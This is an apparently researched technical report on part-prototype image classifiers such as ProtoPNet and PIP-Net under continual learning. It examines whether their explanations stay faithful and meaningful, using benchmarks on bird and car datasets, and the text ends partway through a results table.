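# Faithfulness and stability of prototype-based explanations under continual learning

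## How part-prototype networks classify and explain, and how classes are added over time

A part-prototype network is an image classifier that compares parts of an image with learned reference parts, called prototypes, and adds up the similarities into a score for each class. These comparisons also serve as the explanation. For example, to see why the network labelled a photograph a red-bellied woodpecker, a user can view the bird's head next to a woodpecker head from the training photographs, and its wing next to a woodpecker wing, with a number for how similar each pair is. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies networks that keep learning after their initial training, typically because new classes are added.

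Suppose an ornithologist has such a network for 150 bird species. She looks at the photograph patch that illustrates each prototype, confirms on test pictures that the head prototypes respond to heads and the wing prototypes to wings, and approves the system. A year later, a colleague trains the same network on 50 more species. The network keeps the old prototypes and their patches. Whether her check still holds depends on what the new training changed, because a prototype is a set of numbers that has meaning only in combination with the layers that feed it.

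### ProtoPNet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), the design that most later work builds on, in *This Looks Like That*. Starting from that paper, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) collected 53 papers on part-prototype models for *This looks like what?*. The papers appeared in leading venues between 2019 and 2025, and most are about images.

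A part-prototype network first passes a 224 × 224 pixel image through a backbone, a stack of convolutional layers that has already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For bird pictures, the backbone produces a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each 128, 256 or 512 numbers long. Each vector, called a latent patch, corresponds to the region of the picture at the same position. A prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues assign ten prototypes to each class, so a network for 200 species has 2,000.

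The network then measures the Euclidean distance d between a prototype and each of the 49 latent patches and converts it to a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small positive constant ε keeps the fraction finite when d is zero. The similarity is highest for a perfect match and falls towards zero as the distance grows. The designers enlarge the map of 49 similarities to the size of the image and lay it over the image as a heat map. Only the largest of the 49 passes to the last layer, so each prototype contributes only its best match in the image. The last layer computes a weighted sum of these maxima for each class, and a softmax turns the class scores into probabilities.

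In this example with invented numbers, ε = 0.0001, logarithms are natural, and the network has only three prototypes, two for the cardinal and one for the tanager. The cardinal's score for one photograph is calculated as follows.

| Prototype | Smallest d² in the grid | Similarity | Weight for "cardinal" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal, head | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1 | 4.61 |
| Cardinal, wing | 0.1 | 2.40 | 1 | 2.40 |
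| Tanager, breast | 1 | 0.69 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| Score | | | | 6.66 |

The logarithm makes the score very sensitive to distance close to a prototype and fairly insensitive far from it. If the head patch drifted from d² = 0.01 to d² = 0.1 (from 0.1 to about 0.32 in plain distance), the cardinal's score would fall by 2.2 points. A move from d² = 1 to d² = 4 would lower it by less than half a point. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, a woodpecker's head scores 6.499 against the prototypical head of its species, and its wing scores 4.392 against the prototypical wing.

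Training has three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together while the last layer stays fixed, with weight 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. The training loss is the ordinary classification loss plus two costs. The cluster cost is the squared distance from an image's closest latent patch to the closest prototype of the correct class, averaged over the training images. Lowering it pulls at least one patch of each cardinal photograph towards a cardinal prototype. The separation cost is the same average computed over the prototypes of all the wrong classes, with a minus sign in front, so lowering it pushes cardinal photographs away from tanager prototypes. The network receives one species label per picture and no information about parts such as heads or wings, so a person has to inspect the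 result to find out whether a given prototype landed on a head.

The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from the training images of its class. The prototype then equals the vector that the backbone computes for one location in one photograph, which justifies showing that photograph as what the prototype represents. To crop the source patch, Chen and colleagues run the photograph through the trained network, enlarge the prototype's similarity map, and take the smallest rectangle containing all pixels at or above the map's 95th percentile.

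The third stage adjusts only the last layer. A penalty on the weights between prototypes and other classes pulls them from −0.5 towards zero, so explanations rest mostly on what a bird resembles and little on what it doesn't. Training can repeat the three stages in a cycle. Later descriptions simplify some of this. Elhadri and colleagues write that ProtoPNet constrains its last-layer weights to be positive, and the CIP-Net paper gives the similarity as the negative squared distance, but the original ProtoPNet does neither.

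Overwriting 2,000 vectors after the backbone has settled could in principle wreck the classifier. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when it does no harm. It concerns an image that the network classifies correctly before projection, and it assumes that:

- the latent patch closest to each prototype is still the closest after projection;
- every class has the same number of prototypes, m′;
- the last-layer weights are 1 within a class and 0 between classes;
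- no prototype moves far, relative to its distance from the image's nearest latent patch.

The limit on how far a prototype may move depends on a number δ between 0 and 1 and on the prototype's distance from the nearest image patch before the move. At δ = 0.5, a prototype of the correct class may move by at most 22% of this distance, and the distance may not exceed 0.71. A prototype of any other class may move by at most 18% of its distance, minus √ε, where ε is the small constant in the similarity function. Under these conditions, the correct class's score falls by at most m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m′ is the number of prototypes per class, and no other class's score rises by more than that. The prediction therefore stays the same if the top two scores initially differ by at least twice this amount.

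The theorem requires a large margin. Since (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is greater than 2 for every permitted δ, with ten prototypes per class the guarantee applies only when the two leading scores differ by more than 13.8. For comparison, the woodpecker's head and wing similarities add up to 10.9. Many correct predictions will fall outside the theorem, though projection may still leave them unchanged. The assumption about the weights is false at the first projection, when the weights between classes are still −0.5. The theorem also assumes a fixed backbone, so it covers prototypes moving onto latent patches but not the movement of the patches themselves during continual learning.

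ProtoPNet loses little accuracy by using prototypes. On cropped bird photographs, its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same backbone without prototypes, and it was higher with two of the six backbones.

### PIP-Net

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) kept part scoring but dropped the prototype vectors. They were concerned that ProtoPNet's loss terms push images of one class towards shared prototypes even when the images share no visible part, so one prototype can end up representing two unrelated things.

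In PIP-Net, each prototype is a channel of the backbone's output. A backbone that produces D numbers at each grid position therefore gives D candidate prototypes, 768 with ConvNeXt-tiny and 2,048 with ResNet50. A softmax across the channels makes the D numbers at each position positive and sum to one, and Nauta and colleagues read each number as the probability that the patch belongs to that prototype. Because the sum is fixed, if further training raises one channel at some position, the others must fall there. The network then takes each channel's maximum over all positions as its presence score, which lies between 0 and 1 and expresses whether the part occurs anywhere in the image. The class score is a weighted sum of the presence scores, with weights that are never negative and mostly zero. For example, presence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 with weights of 5, 3 and 4 give a class score of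 6.9. When no known part appears in the image, all classes score near zero, and the network can abstain.

Two losses shape the channels before any labels are used. One of them, the alignment loss, compares two altered views of each picture. *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) describes how these views are made. The training procedure rotates, shears or shifts the picture once, then changes colour, brightness or sharpness separately for each view, with a slight crop, so that a given grid position still shows roughly the same spot in both. The loss is the negative logarithm of the dot product of the two views' softmax vectors at each position, averaged over the grid. If the two views give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) over two channels, the dot product is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. If both give (0.5, 0.5), the loss is 0.69 even though they agree completely.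 The loss reaches zero only when both views put everything on the same channel, so it rewards both agreement and decisiveness.

The tanh loss prevents the network from minimising the alignment loss by assigning every patch of every image to one channel. It sums each channel's presence scores over a batch of images, applies a tanh, which levels off at 1, and penalises channels whose result is near zero. Each prototype must therefore appear somewhere in a batch, but beyond that it matters little how often. This allows for some features, such as sky, being more common than others, such as a crest.

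PIP-Net trains for ten epochs (passes through the training images) with these two losses, then for sixty more with a classification loss added. In this second phase, the class scores pass through a function that encourages smaller weights for irrelevant prototypes, and weights below 0.001 become zero. On the bird photographs, 495 of the 768 channels kept a non-zero weight, and a prediction used about four of them for the predicted class. Accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet in the same table. However, the two models used different backbones, and PIP-Net's backbone for birds was pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs.

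PIP-Net has no projection step because it has no prototype vectors for training patches to replace. Instead, a search of the training images after training finds the patches with the highest presence scores for each prototype, and these are displayed to show what it stands for. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025), which builds on PIP-Net, shows the top ten. These patches are a sample of what activates the prototype's channel, so the link between picture and prototype is looser than in ProtoPNet, where each prototype exactly equals one latent patch, at least when training ends.

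### Learning new classes

Continual-learning research delivers the training data in batches and asks how well the network performs on all of it at the end. In the common experimental form, which the two methods for prototype networks also follow, the researchers divide the classes of a dataset into disjoint groups, or tasks, and train on one group after another. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish settings by what the network knows at test time. In task-incremental learning someone tells it which task an image comes from. The ornithologist's network would know that a picture shows one of the fifty new species and would only have to choose among those. In class-incremental learning it gets the picture alone and must choose among all 200, including between species it never saw in the same round of training. That is much harder. (Their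 remaining type, domain-incremental learning, keeps the classes and changes the conditions, for instance the lighting.)

The central difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network rapidly loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. In *From Joint Risk to Decision Invariance*, Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2026) trace this to backbone updates that serve only the current classes and shift the feature vectors of old classes across the decision boundaries that once separated them. In a ProtoPNet, the latent patches of photographs from old classes would move relative to the old prototypes, and where the similarity curve is steep, even small shifts would greatly lower the similarity scores.

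Exemplar-free learning rules out the obvious remedy, which is to keep the old images and train on everything again. The literature on prototype networks has adopted this rule, and *ICICLE* (Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2023) forbids saving any data from earlier tasks. Read literally, this would bar even the source patches that the explanation displays, but the paper goes on to specifically exclude a store of old images for training. Zhu and colleagues keep summary statistics, namely the mean and covariance of each old class's features, and still count their method as exemplar-free. Papers in that tradition often call such a class mean a "prototype", but it does not represent a part of an image, such as a bird's wing, as a ProtoPNet prototype does. Without the old images, a ProtoPNet's old prototypes cannot be projected again once the backbone has changed.

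A network that resists change holds on to what it knows and learns new classes badly, and one that adapts freely does the reverse. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on this stability–plasticity trade-off, groups the remedies into limits on how parameters may change, renewed training on earlier data, and separate parameters for each task. "Stability" here means retained knowledge in general and not constant explanations. Six methods recur in the experiments on prototype networks or in the literature around them:

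- Fine-tuning trains the network on the new classes with no protection for the old ones.
- Freezing leaves the backbone as it was, so that new classes must make do with existing features.
- EWC (elastic weight consolidation) estimates how much each parameter mattered for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones.
- LwF (learning without forgetting) feeds the new images to a saved copy of the old network and trains the updated network to reproduce the old outputs.
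- LwM (learning without memorizing) extends this to attention maps, so that the updated network also has to attend to the same regions.
- Replay mixes old images, or synthetic substitutes for them, into the new training data; with stored images it breaks the exemplar-free rule.

Rymarczyk and colleagues tested the two extremes, fine-tuning and freezing, on a modified ProtoPNet that learned 200 bird species in four tasks. After the last task, when the network was given each image's task at test time, fine-tuning had 75.9% accuracy on the newest group of species and 0.7% on the first. Freezing had 80.6% on the first group but only 45% to 52% on the three later ones. Without the task information, freezing's accuracy on the first group fell to 57.0%, and fine-tuning's was zero on every group but the last.

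Freezing the backbone and the old prototypes helps the ornithologist because an old prototype then produces the same similarity map for a given picture as on the day she checked it. A prediction can still change in the class-incremental setting, since a new species may outscore the old one. Freezing also weakens performance on later groups, and the two methods made for this problem try to reduce that loss. ICICLE lets the backbone change, gives each task its own set of prototypes and penalises changes in how the old prototypes respond. *CIP-Net* (Di Valerio, Proietti and colleagues, 2025) starts from PIP-Net and shares one pool of prototypes among all tasks.

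Both methods use the same two datasets, which ProtoPNet and PIP-Net used before them. CUB-200-2011 contains photographs of 200 bird species, and Stanford Cars covers 196 car models. Both datasets are fine-grained, meaning that many classes have the same parts and differ in the details of those parts. Rymarczyk and colleagues split the birds into 4, 10 or 20 tasks and the cars into 4, 7 or 14, and Di Valerio and colleagues used the same splits. If the classes are divided evenly, each task has 50, 20 or 10 bird species, or 49, 28 or 14 car models. The last step of the four-task bird split matches the ornithologist's situation, with 150 species learned and 50 to come. CUB also records the pixel positions of 15 body parts. ProtoPNet and PIP-Net do not train on these positions, so researchers can use them afterwards to test whether a prototype consistently corresponds to one part of the bird.

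## What makes a prototype explanation faithful

Before asking whether the ornithologist's approval of her network survives a year of retraining, one has to know what she could establish on the day she gave it. She looked at a heat map over a woodpecker's head, a source patch beside it and a number for the similarity. From these she could draw three separate conclusions about what the network did:

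- The score claim: the similarities produced the class score. This is true if the score equals the sum of similarity times weight over all prototypes, and nothing else enters it.
- The location claim: the highlighted region produced the similarity. This is true if pixels outside the region can change in any way without changing the similarity.
- The source claim: the source patch shows what the prototype responds to. This is true if a part of a new image gets a high similarity when, and only when, a person would say that it looks like the source patch.

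An explanation can be faithful in one of these respects and unfaithful in another. ProtoPNet's architecture guarantees the score claim but not the location claim, because a latent patch can depend on pixels far from its place in the grid. It guarantees the source claim only for the source patch itself, and only right after projection, when that patch's latent vector is at distance zero from the prototype. PIP-Net doesn't have even this guarantee because it has no projection step.

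Cynthia Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's designers, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable in themselves, in place of black boxes with explanations added afterwards. For prototypes, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A method that explains a finished black box only approximates it, and the approximation can be wrong.
2. A part-prototype network computes its class scores from similarities between image parts and prototypes.
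3. The explanation displays those similarities, the image region behind each one and the training patch it refers to.
4. A user who reads the explanation therefore reads the computation itself.

Premise 1 has good support. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) cite studies in which after-the-fact heat maps were insensitive to the model's weights or open to manipulation. Premise 2 just describes the architecture. Premise 3 is the problem because it treats a cell of a 7 × 7 grid as a region of the photograph and a vector as a picture, and assumes that the user sees enough of the similarities.

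### How many similarities settle a prediction

The score claim holds for the full list of similarities. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) criticize other aspects of ProtoPNet in *Keep the Faith*, but they accept that the last layer is linear and that its contributions add up. They would drop the logarithm between distance and similarity, because it means that contributions to the score are not proportional to the distances behind the heat map.

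But a network for 200 species has 2,000 prototypes, too many for a user to read through. In practice, a ProtoPNet explanation shows about as many prototypes as each class has, usually ten. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) ask how many similarities a user would have to see for the prediction to follow from them. They start with an invented network that has five prototypes and two penguin species.

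| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor, beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor, neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal, beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal, crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The royal penguin wins 115 to 47. An explanation that shows only the top prototype would list the royal beak, with a score of 8, and imply that no other prototype scored higher. Suppose another picture has the same royal beak score, but scores 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the emperor neck patch. Its top-one explanation is identical, but the emperor penguin wins 137 to 115.

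An abductive latent explanation excludes such cases because it is a set of statements about similarities that guarantees the same class for every image that satisfies them. It is subset-minimal if removing any statement would lose that guarantee. Checking a candidate set means assuming the least favorable values it allows for the other similarities. If the set contains only the royal beak, the other four similarities could lie anywhere from 0 to 8, and the emperor penguin could easily win. Adding the next-highest similarity, the emperor neck patch at 3, limits the remaining three to at most 3. The worst case for the royal penguin is then an emperor beak at 3, a black back at 3 and no crests, and it still wins by 95 points to 81. These two statements are therefore enough, even though the neck patch is evidence for the emperor penguin.

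This procedure, called top-k, goes down the list of prototypes until the prediction holds even in the worst case. Soria and colleagues add two procedures that work with pairs of one latent patch and one prototype. The first uses the triangle inequality to bound many distances from a single known one. If a latent patch is at distance 1 from the cardinal-head prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from the tanager-breast prototype, then the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the tanager breast. The second treats a patch at a known distance from a prototype as a point on a sphere around it. Two known distances place the patch where two spheres intersect, and a smaller sphere encloses that intersection. If the spheres have radii of 3 and 4 and their centres are 5 apart, the enclosing sphere has a radius of 2.4. Both procedures add pairs until the prediction is certain, then remove every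 pair they don't need. Unlike earlier formal methods that worked on pixels, they need no calls to an automated prover.

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet for each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The top-k lists had these average lengths:

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
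| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CUB birds | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

Ten similarities were enough on average only for the digits. On the birds, with the triangle inequality, a correct prediction required 671 pairs and a wrong one required all 98,000 in the similarity grid.

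Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all ProtoPNet explanations of the usual kind are misleading for these models, but the averages alone don't quite show that. Correctly classified cars need a mean of 12.3 similarities, so ten may well be enough for many of them. The true minimum could also be lower than the computed one, because the worst case includes combinations of similarities that perhaps no photograph would produce. For the birds, though, neither point is likely to account for the gap between ten and 217.

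In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extended the method to networks that do not rely on Euclidean distance, and the length of the lists turned out to depend heavily on the design. On CUB, the top-k lists averaged:

- 314 similarities for ProtoPNet;
- 95 for a version whose prototypes are Gaussian distributions;
- 67 for ProtoPool, in which classes share prototypes;
- 58 for TesNet, which compares the directions of vectors and not their distance;
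- 18 for PIP-Net, with a standard deviation of 38.

Much of PIP-Net's advantage comes from how it computes class scores. Because most weights are zero, the few prototypes with a weight for the predicted class determine that class's score exactly, and the limit of 1 on presence scores caps the score of every other class. The softmax also helps, because a high value in one channel leaves little for the others at the same position. However, 18 is a favourable case, as PIP-Net's shortest lists averaged 103 on flowers and 30 on pets.

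Nauta and colleagues' count of about four prototypes behind a typical PIP-Net bird prediction is consistent with these figures, because it includes only the prototypes that supported the winning class. A guarantee also has to exclude the other 199 classes. The top few rows of an explanation are therefore accurate but not enough to guarantee the prediction. Since the missing information is mostly about rival classes, showing the runner-up's strongest prototypes next to the winner's would probably help more than a longer list for the winner.

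### Where in the image a similarity comes from

Enlarging ProtoPNet's 7 × 7 similarity map to image size spreads each score over roughly 32 × 32 pixels and blends it with its neighbours. The box around the top 5% of the enlarged map covers at least 2,500 pixels, whether the prototype responds to an eye or to the whole bird.

The enlargement also assumes that a latent patch describes the pixels underneath it. The pixels that can influence a latent patch make up its receptive field. One 3 × 3 convolution gives a receptive field of 3 × 3 pixels, and a second expands it to 5 × 5. Each time the network halves the resolution, later layers widen the field twice as fast. According to Wolf and colleagues, each latent patch's receptive field covers the whole image in the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet backbones that ProtoPNet uses.

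They prove with a tiny network that position in the grid need not match position in the image. The network has two convolutional layers, each with a 3 × 3 kernel that has a one in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so each output copies the value diagonally above and to the left. If only the top left pixel of a 3 × 3 image is on, the first layer moves the signal to the centre. The second layer, which also halves the resolution, moves it to the bottom right cell of a 2 × 2 grid. When the map is enlarged to the size of the image, it highlights the bottom right corner, where every pixel is off. No trained backbone looks like this, so the proof shows that the architecture does not guarantee the location claim, but not how badly real networks violate it.

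Wolf and colleagues call an explanation method faithful only if it satisfies six axioms from the literature on attribution maps, which divide a model's output among the input pixels. They find that ProtoPNet's heat maps break three of them. Dummy requires that a pixel with no effect gets no credit, and the tiny network violates it. Completeness requires that the credits add up to the output. Sensitivity requires that a pixel that matters gets some credit, which cutting the map off at the 95th percentile prevents. Breaking Completeness matters less, because only the map's largest value is used in the score and nobody designed the map to add up to the output. Breaking Dummy matters more, because users take the box to mean that the pixels inside it counted and the others did not.

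Their repair, ProtoPFaith, keeps the trained prototypes and replaces the enlarged grid with Shapley values. The Shapley value of a pixel is the average change in the output when that pixel joins a set of others, taken over every order in which the pixels could arrive:

ψᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) )

Here n is the number of pixels, and f(S) is the output when a neutral value replaces every pixel outside S. Suppose an image has only two regions, a bird's head and the background, and a prototype's similarity is 0 for a blank image, 2 for the head alone, 0 for the background alone and 5 for both. The head adds 2 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 3.5. The background adds 0 or 3, so its value is 1.5, and the two values sum to 5. For thousands of pixels, an exact calculation would take exponentially many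 runs of the network, so ProtoPFaith approximates it by converting the network into one that passes means and variances from layer to layer. ProtoPFaith applies the calculation to the distance between prototype and image.

Wolf and colleagues compared the two kinds of map by taking the source image of every prototype, where the distance is zero, and removing pixels in the order of importance that each map gave. If a map is good, removing the pixels it ranks highest should move the image away from the prototype fastest, giving a more negative score. On CUB, ProtoPNet's maps scored −0.0004 and ProtoPFaith's −3.7. The scores were −0.002 and −1.9 on photographs of dogs, and −0.001 and −8.8 on chest X-rays. The test somewhat favours Shapley values, because they estimate the effect of removing pixels, which is what the score measures. Even so, it is striking that removing the pixels ProtoPNet ranked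 highest made almost no difference.

The new maps cover most of the bird's head and body and much of the background. Wolf and colleagues infer that the prototypes encode most of the image, and acknowledge that this makes the maps harder to interpret. If they are right, no small source patch can faithfully represent a prototype. ProtoPFaith also explains a finished network after the fact, which is the kind of explanation prototypes were supposed to make unnecessary.

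Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured the violation in trained networks, in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They define spatial misalignment for a prototype p and an image x as

Δ = max ‖ s(p, x) − s(p, x′) ‖

where s is the similarity map and x′ ranges over all images that agree with x inside the highlighted region. If Δ is zero, the location claim is true. Nobody can try every x′, so the benchmark looks for a bad one. For each CUB test image, it takes the prototype with the highest similarity and draws a box around the top 10% of its map. It then alters the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, in whatever direction lowers the prototype's similarity. Because a stronger search might find something worse, the results are lower bounds on the worst case. They say little about how often ordinary changes to the background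 would have such an effect.

The benchmark measures how far the box moves (as the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them), how much similarity the prototype loses, how many prototypes of other classes come to rank above it, and how accuracy changes. Besides ProtoPNet, TesNet and ProtoPool, Sacha and colleagues tested ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. All four used a ResNet-34 backbone.

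| Model | Box moved | Similarity lost | Prototypes overtaking | Accuracy before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% / 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, repaired | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% / 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% / 75.8% |
| TesNet, repaired | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6% / 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% / 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, repaired | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2% / 77.4% |
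| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% / 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, repaired | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9% / 78.0% |

ProtoPNet thus kept about three quarters of its similarity under an attack on everything outside the box. But the logarithm compresses distances, so a modest drop in similarity can mean a large change in distance. For the cardinal's head, with a similarity of 4.61, a 24% drop means the squared distance tripled. With a VGG16 backbone, similarity fell by only 7.0%, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to a narrower receptive field. TesNet stayed resilient when they removed its special loss terms, so they suspect the resilience comes from its similarity function.

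The repair has two parts. The first, an alignment loss, penalises differences between a training image's similarity map and the map the network produces when everything outside a prototype's highlighted region is blacked out. This requires a second pass through the network, which lengthens training by about 40%. The second, masking augmentation, covers one to six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training images. On the birds, masking alone reduced ProtoPNet's loss of similarity to 5.0% and raised its accuracy to 78.6%. On Stanford Cars, masking alone barely changed the figure (28.4% before, 28.3% after), but adding the alignment loss cut it to 1.3% with no real drop in accuracy. Training can therefore make the location claim nearly true of a convolutional network, at least against this attack.

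Vision transformers make the problem worse. A transformer cuts the image into small squares and represents each as a vector, called a token. Its attention layers mix information between all the tokens, so after a few layers the token over the beak also carries evidence from the wing. Tomczyk and colleagues audited five part-based and prototype-based transformer classifiers. They encoded each explained region on its own, deleting all other tokens before the first layer, and checked whether the classifier still worked. On CUB, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points for two of the classifiers, 40 for a transformer version of ProtoPNet, 48 for ProtoPFormer, and 82 for ProtoViT, which left ProtoViT close to chance.

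Some of that loss may have occurred only because the networks had not been trained on isolated regions. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore retrained the last layers under isolation, but accuracy recovered only partly. A test on pixels supported the same conclusion. When they painted over a part with the image's mean colour, existing models still assigned it 75% to 95% of its original evidence.

Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, makes the location claim true by construction, or nearly so. It divides the object into six parts and encodes each using only that part's squares of the image. Information that depends on two parts together, such as a beak that is long relative to the head, can enter only through a separate term for that pair. With six parts there are at most 15 pairs, and the class score is the exact sum of the part terms and pair terms. In the painting test, 3% of the evidence remained,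 which came from the coloured patch itself. The contributions in its explanations correlate at 0.94 with the measured effect of removing a part, compared with 0.34 for the best competing method. Each part's term still depends on the rest of the picture in one way, because it is weighted by the part's share of the object's visible area. Hiding the tail therefore slightly raises the weight of the head. Mean accuracy across 11 benchmarks was higher than that of the leaking classifiers, so isolating the parts need not reduce accuracy, although the main model uses a very large pretrained backbone.

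### What the source patch shows

A network could satisfy the location claim perfectly and still respond to something in the highlighted region that no person would notice. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that displaying a pair of patches explains something only if the network rates patches as similar for the same reasons the user does. Otherwise the user would have to interpret the latent vectors, which are as opaque as the inside of any other network. They therefore tested both directions of the source claim on ProtoPNets trained on CUB.

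Hoffmann and colleagues' "head on stomach" experiment tests whether a high similarity implies a visible resemblance. They take a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype matches the bird's head, and add noise that lowers the similarity there and raises it elsewhere, such as on the belly. The noise changes each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, too little for a person to see. In the published examples, the head prototype then matches the bird's stomach with a higher similarity than it had with the real head, and the network still classifies the species correctly. The researchers tried to relocate any of the five strongest prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified images, and succeeded for 99.5% of the images with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with a ResNet-34.

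Adversarial noise fools nearly all image networks, as they admit, and an attack on a bird classifier is unlikely. Their other experiment doesn't involve an attacker. They chose 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed all the photographs of those species as low-quality JPEGs, which leaves artefacts that people barely notice. This could easily happen if the pictures came from two websites. ProtoPNets trained on the mixture reached 80% to 82% accuracy on test pictures with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% on the original, uncompressed test pictures.

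The networks had evidently learned to treat the artefacts as a mark of certain species, but the explanations did not reveal this. They showed a bird's wing next to a prototypical wing with a high similarity, which dropped sharply when the same wing appeared without compression. The order of the prototypes also changed, so the network was not merely scaling down all its similarities. The score claim was still true, because those similarities did produce the score. This result is more worrying for the ornithologist because checking that wing prototypes land on wings would not have revealed the problem, and her 50 new species may come from a different archive than the first 150.

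Hoffmann and colleagues tried countermeasures. Training on adversarially altered images cut the success rate of the "head on stomach" attack to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18. Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, reduced accuracy much less. With ResNet-34, accuracy was 77.7% on the original images and 76.6% on the partly compressed set. The similarities became less erratic but still shifted.

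Later work has mostly accepted the criticism and tried to design methods that avoid the problem. Sacha and colleagues list it among the known shortcomings that motivated their benchmark, and point to prototypical relevance propagation, a 2023 technique for tracing a prototype's similarity back to individual pixels. Their own alignment loss would not obviously stop "head on stomach", because the noise is inside the regions that the network compares. PIP-Net's alignment loss comes closer to addressing the compression problem, since its two views of a picture can differ in sharpness, but such training can only remove the invisible cues that its designers thought of varying.

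## What makes a prototype meaningful

Suppose one of the prototypes in the ornithologist's network responds to blue sky, and she reads the explanation for a photograph of a tern. The heat map covers the sky above the bird, the source patch is a piece of sky from a training photograph, and the similarity adds to the tern's score. The score, location and source claims are all true, but she learns nothing from the explanation about what a tern looks like. Another prototype might respond to heads in some photographs and to twigs in others. The network would still use its similarities as the explanation shows, but she would have no word for what the prototype detects.

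A prototype is meaningful to a reader if they can name what it responds to and that name predicts where it will respond in a new image. A prototype that responds to either heads or twigs fails this standard because no single name covers its responses. Testing the standard directly would require a person to judge every prototype, so most researchers instead check prototypes against the body parts annotated in CUB.

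### Tests based on annotated parts

Huang and colleagues introduced two scores for prototypes in 2023, consistency and stability. As *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) describes them, consistency measures whether a prototype covers the same annotated part in different test images of its class. Stability measures whether it stays on that part when researchers add random noise to the image. Suppose a cardinal prototype covers the beak in 27 of 30 cardinal photographs and the wing in the other three. It covers the beak 90% of the time, which is good consistency. If noise makes it switch parts in six of the 30, its stability is 80%.

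PIP-Net's published evaluation uses purity, the share of a prototype's best-matching training patches that show the same object part. If nine of the top ten contain a beak, purity is 90%. A prototype can have high purity and low consistency, because its strongest matches may all be beaks while its weaker ones, which also contribute to scores, are a mixture. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) found that PIP-Net's consistency over a whole test set was notably lower than its published purity. The study also gave PIP-Net a coarser grid than the original (7 × 7, not 28 × 28), so the choice of measure may not explain the whole gap. Still, a user who inspects only the top ten patches sees the same favourable sample that is used to calculate purity.

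The word "stability" is misleading in a discussion of continual learning, because Huang and colleagues' test adds noise to the image and keeps the model fixed, whereas an update changes the model. A prototype could land on the head in every photograph before the update and on the wing in every photograph afterwards, with or without noise. Both versions of the network would score 100% for stability and consistency, yet the ornithologist's notes on that prototype would now be wrong. This report therefore calls the noise test perturbation stability. "Consistency" also has a second meaning. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) uses it for how little the prototypes differ between training runs.

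### What recent networks score

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, applied both of Huang and colleagues' tests to six designs on CUB and added a measure of redundancy called distinctiveness. They draw a box around the point where each prototype of the correct class responds most strongly. For each pair of boxes, they calculate the overlap by dividing the shared area by the total area the two boxes cover. Distinctiveness is one minus the average overlap. The figures below are for five prototypes per class and a DINOv2 ViT-B backbone, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. EvalProtoPNet is Huang and colleagues' own network.

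| Model | Consistency | Perturbation stability | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.3% | 63.8% | 12.0% | 88.2% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 2.8% | 80.4% | 10.3% | 88.1% |
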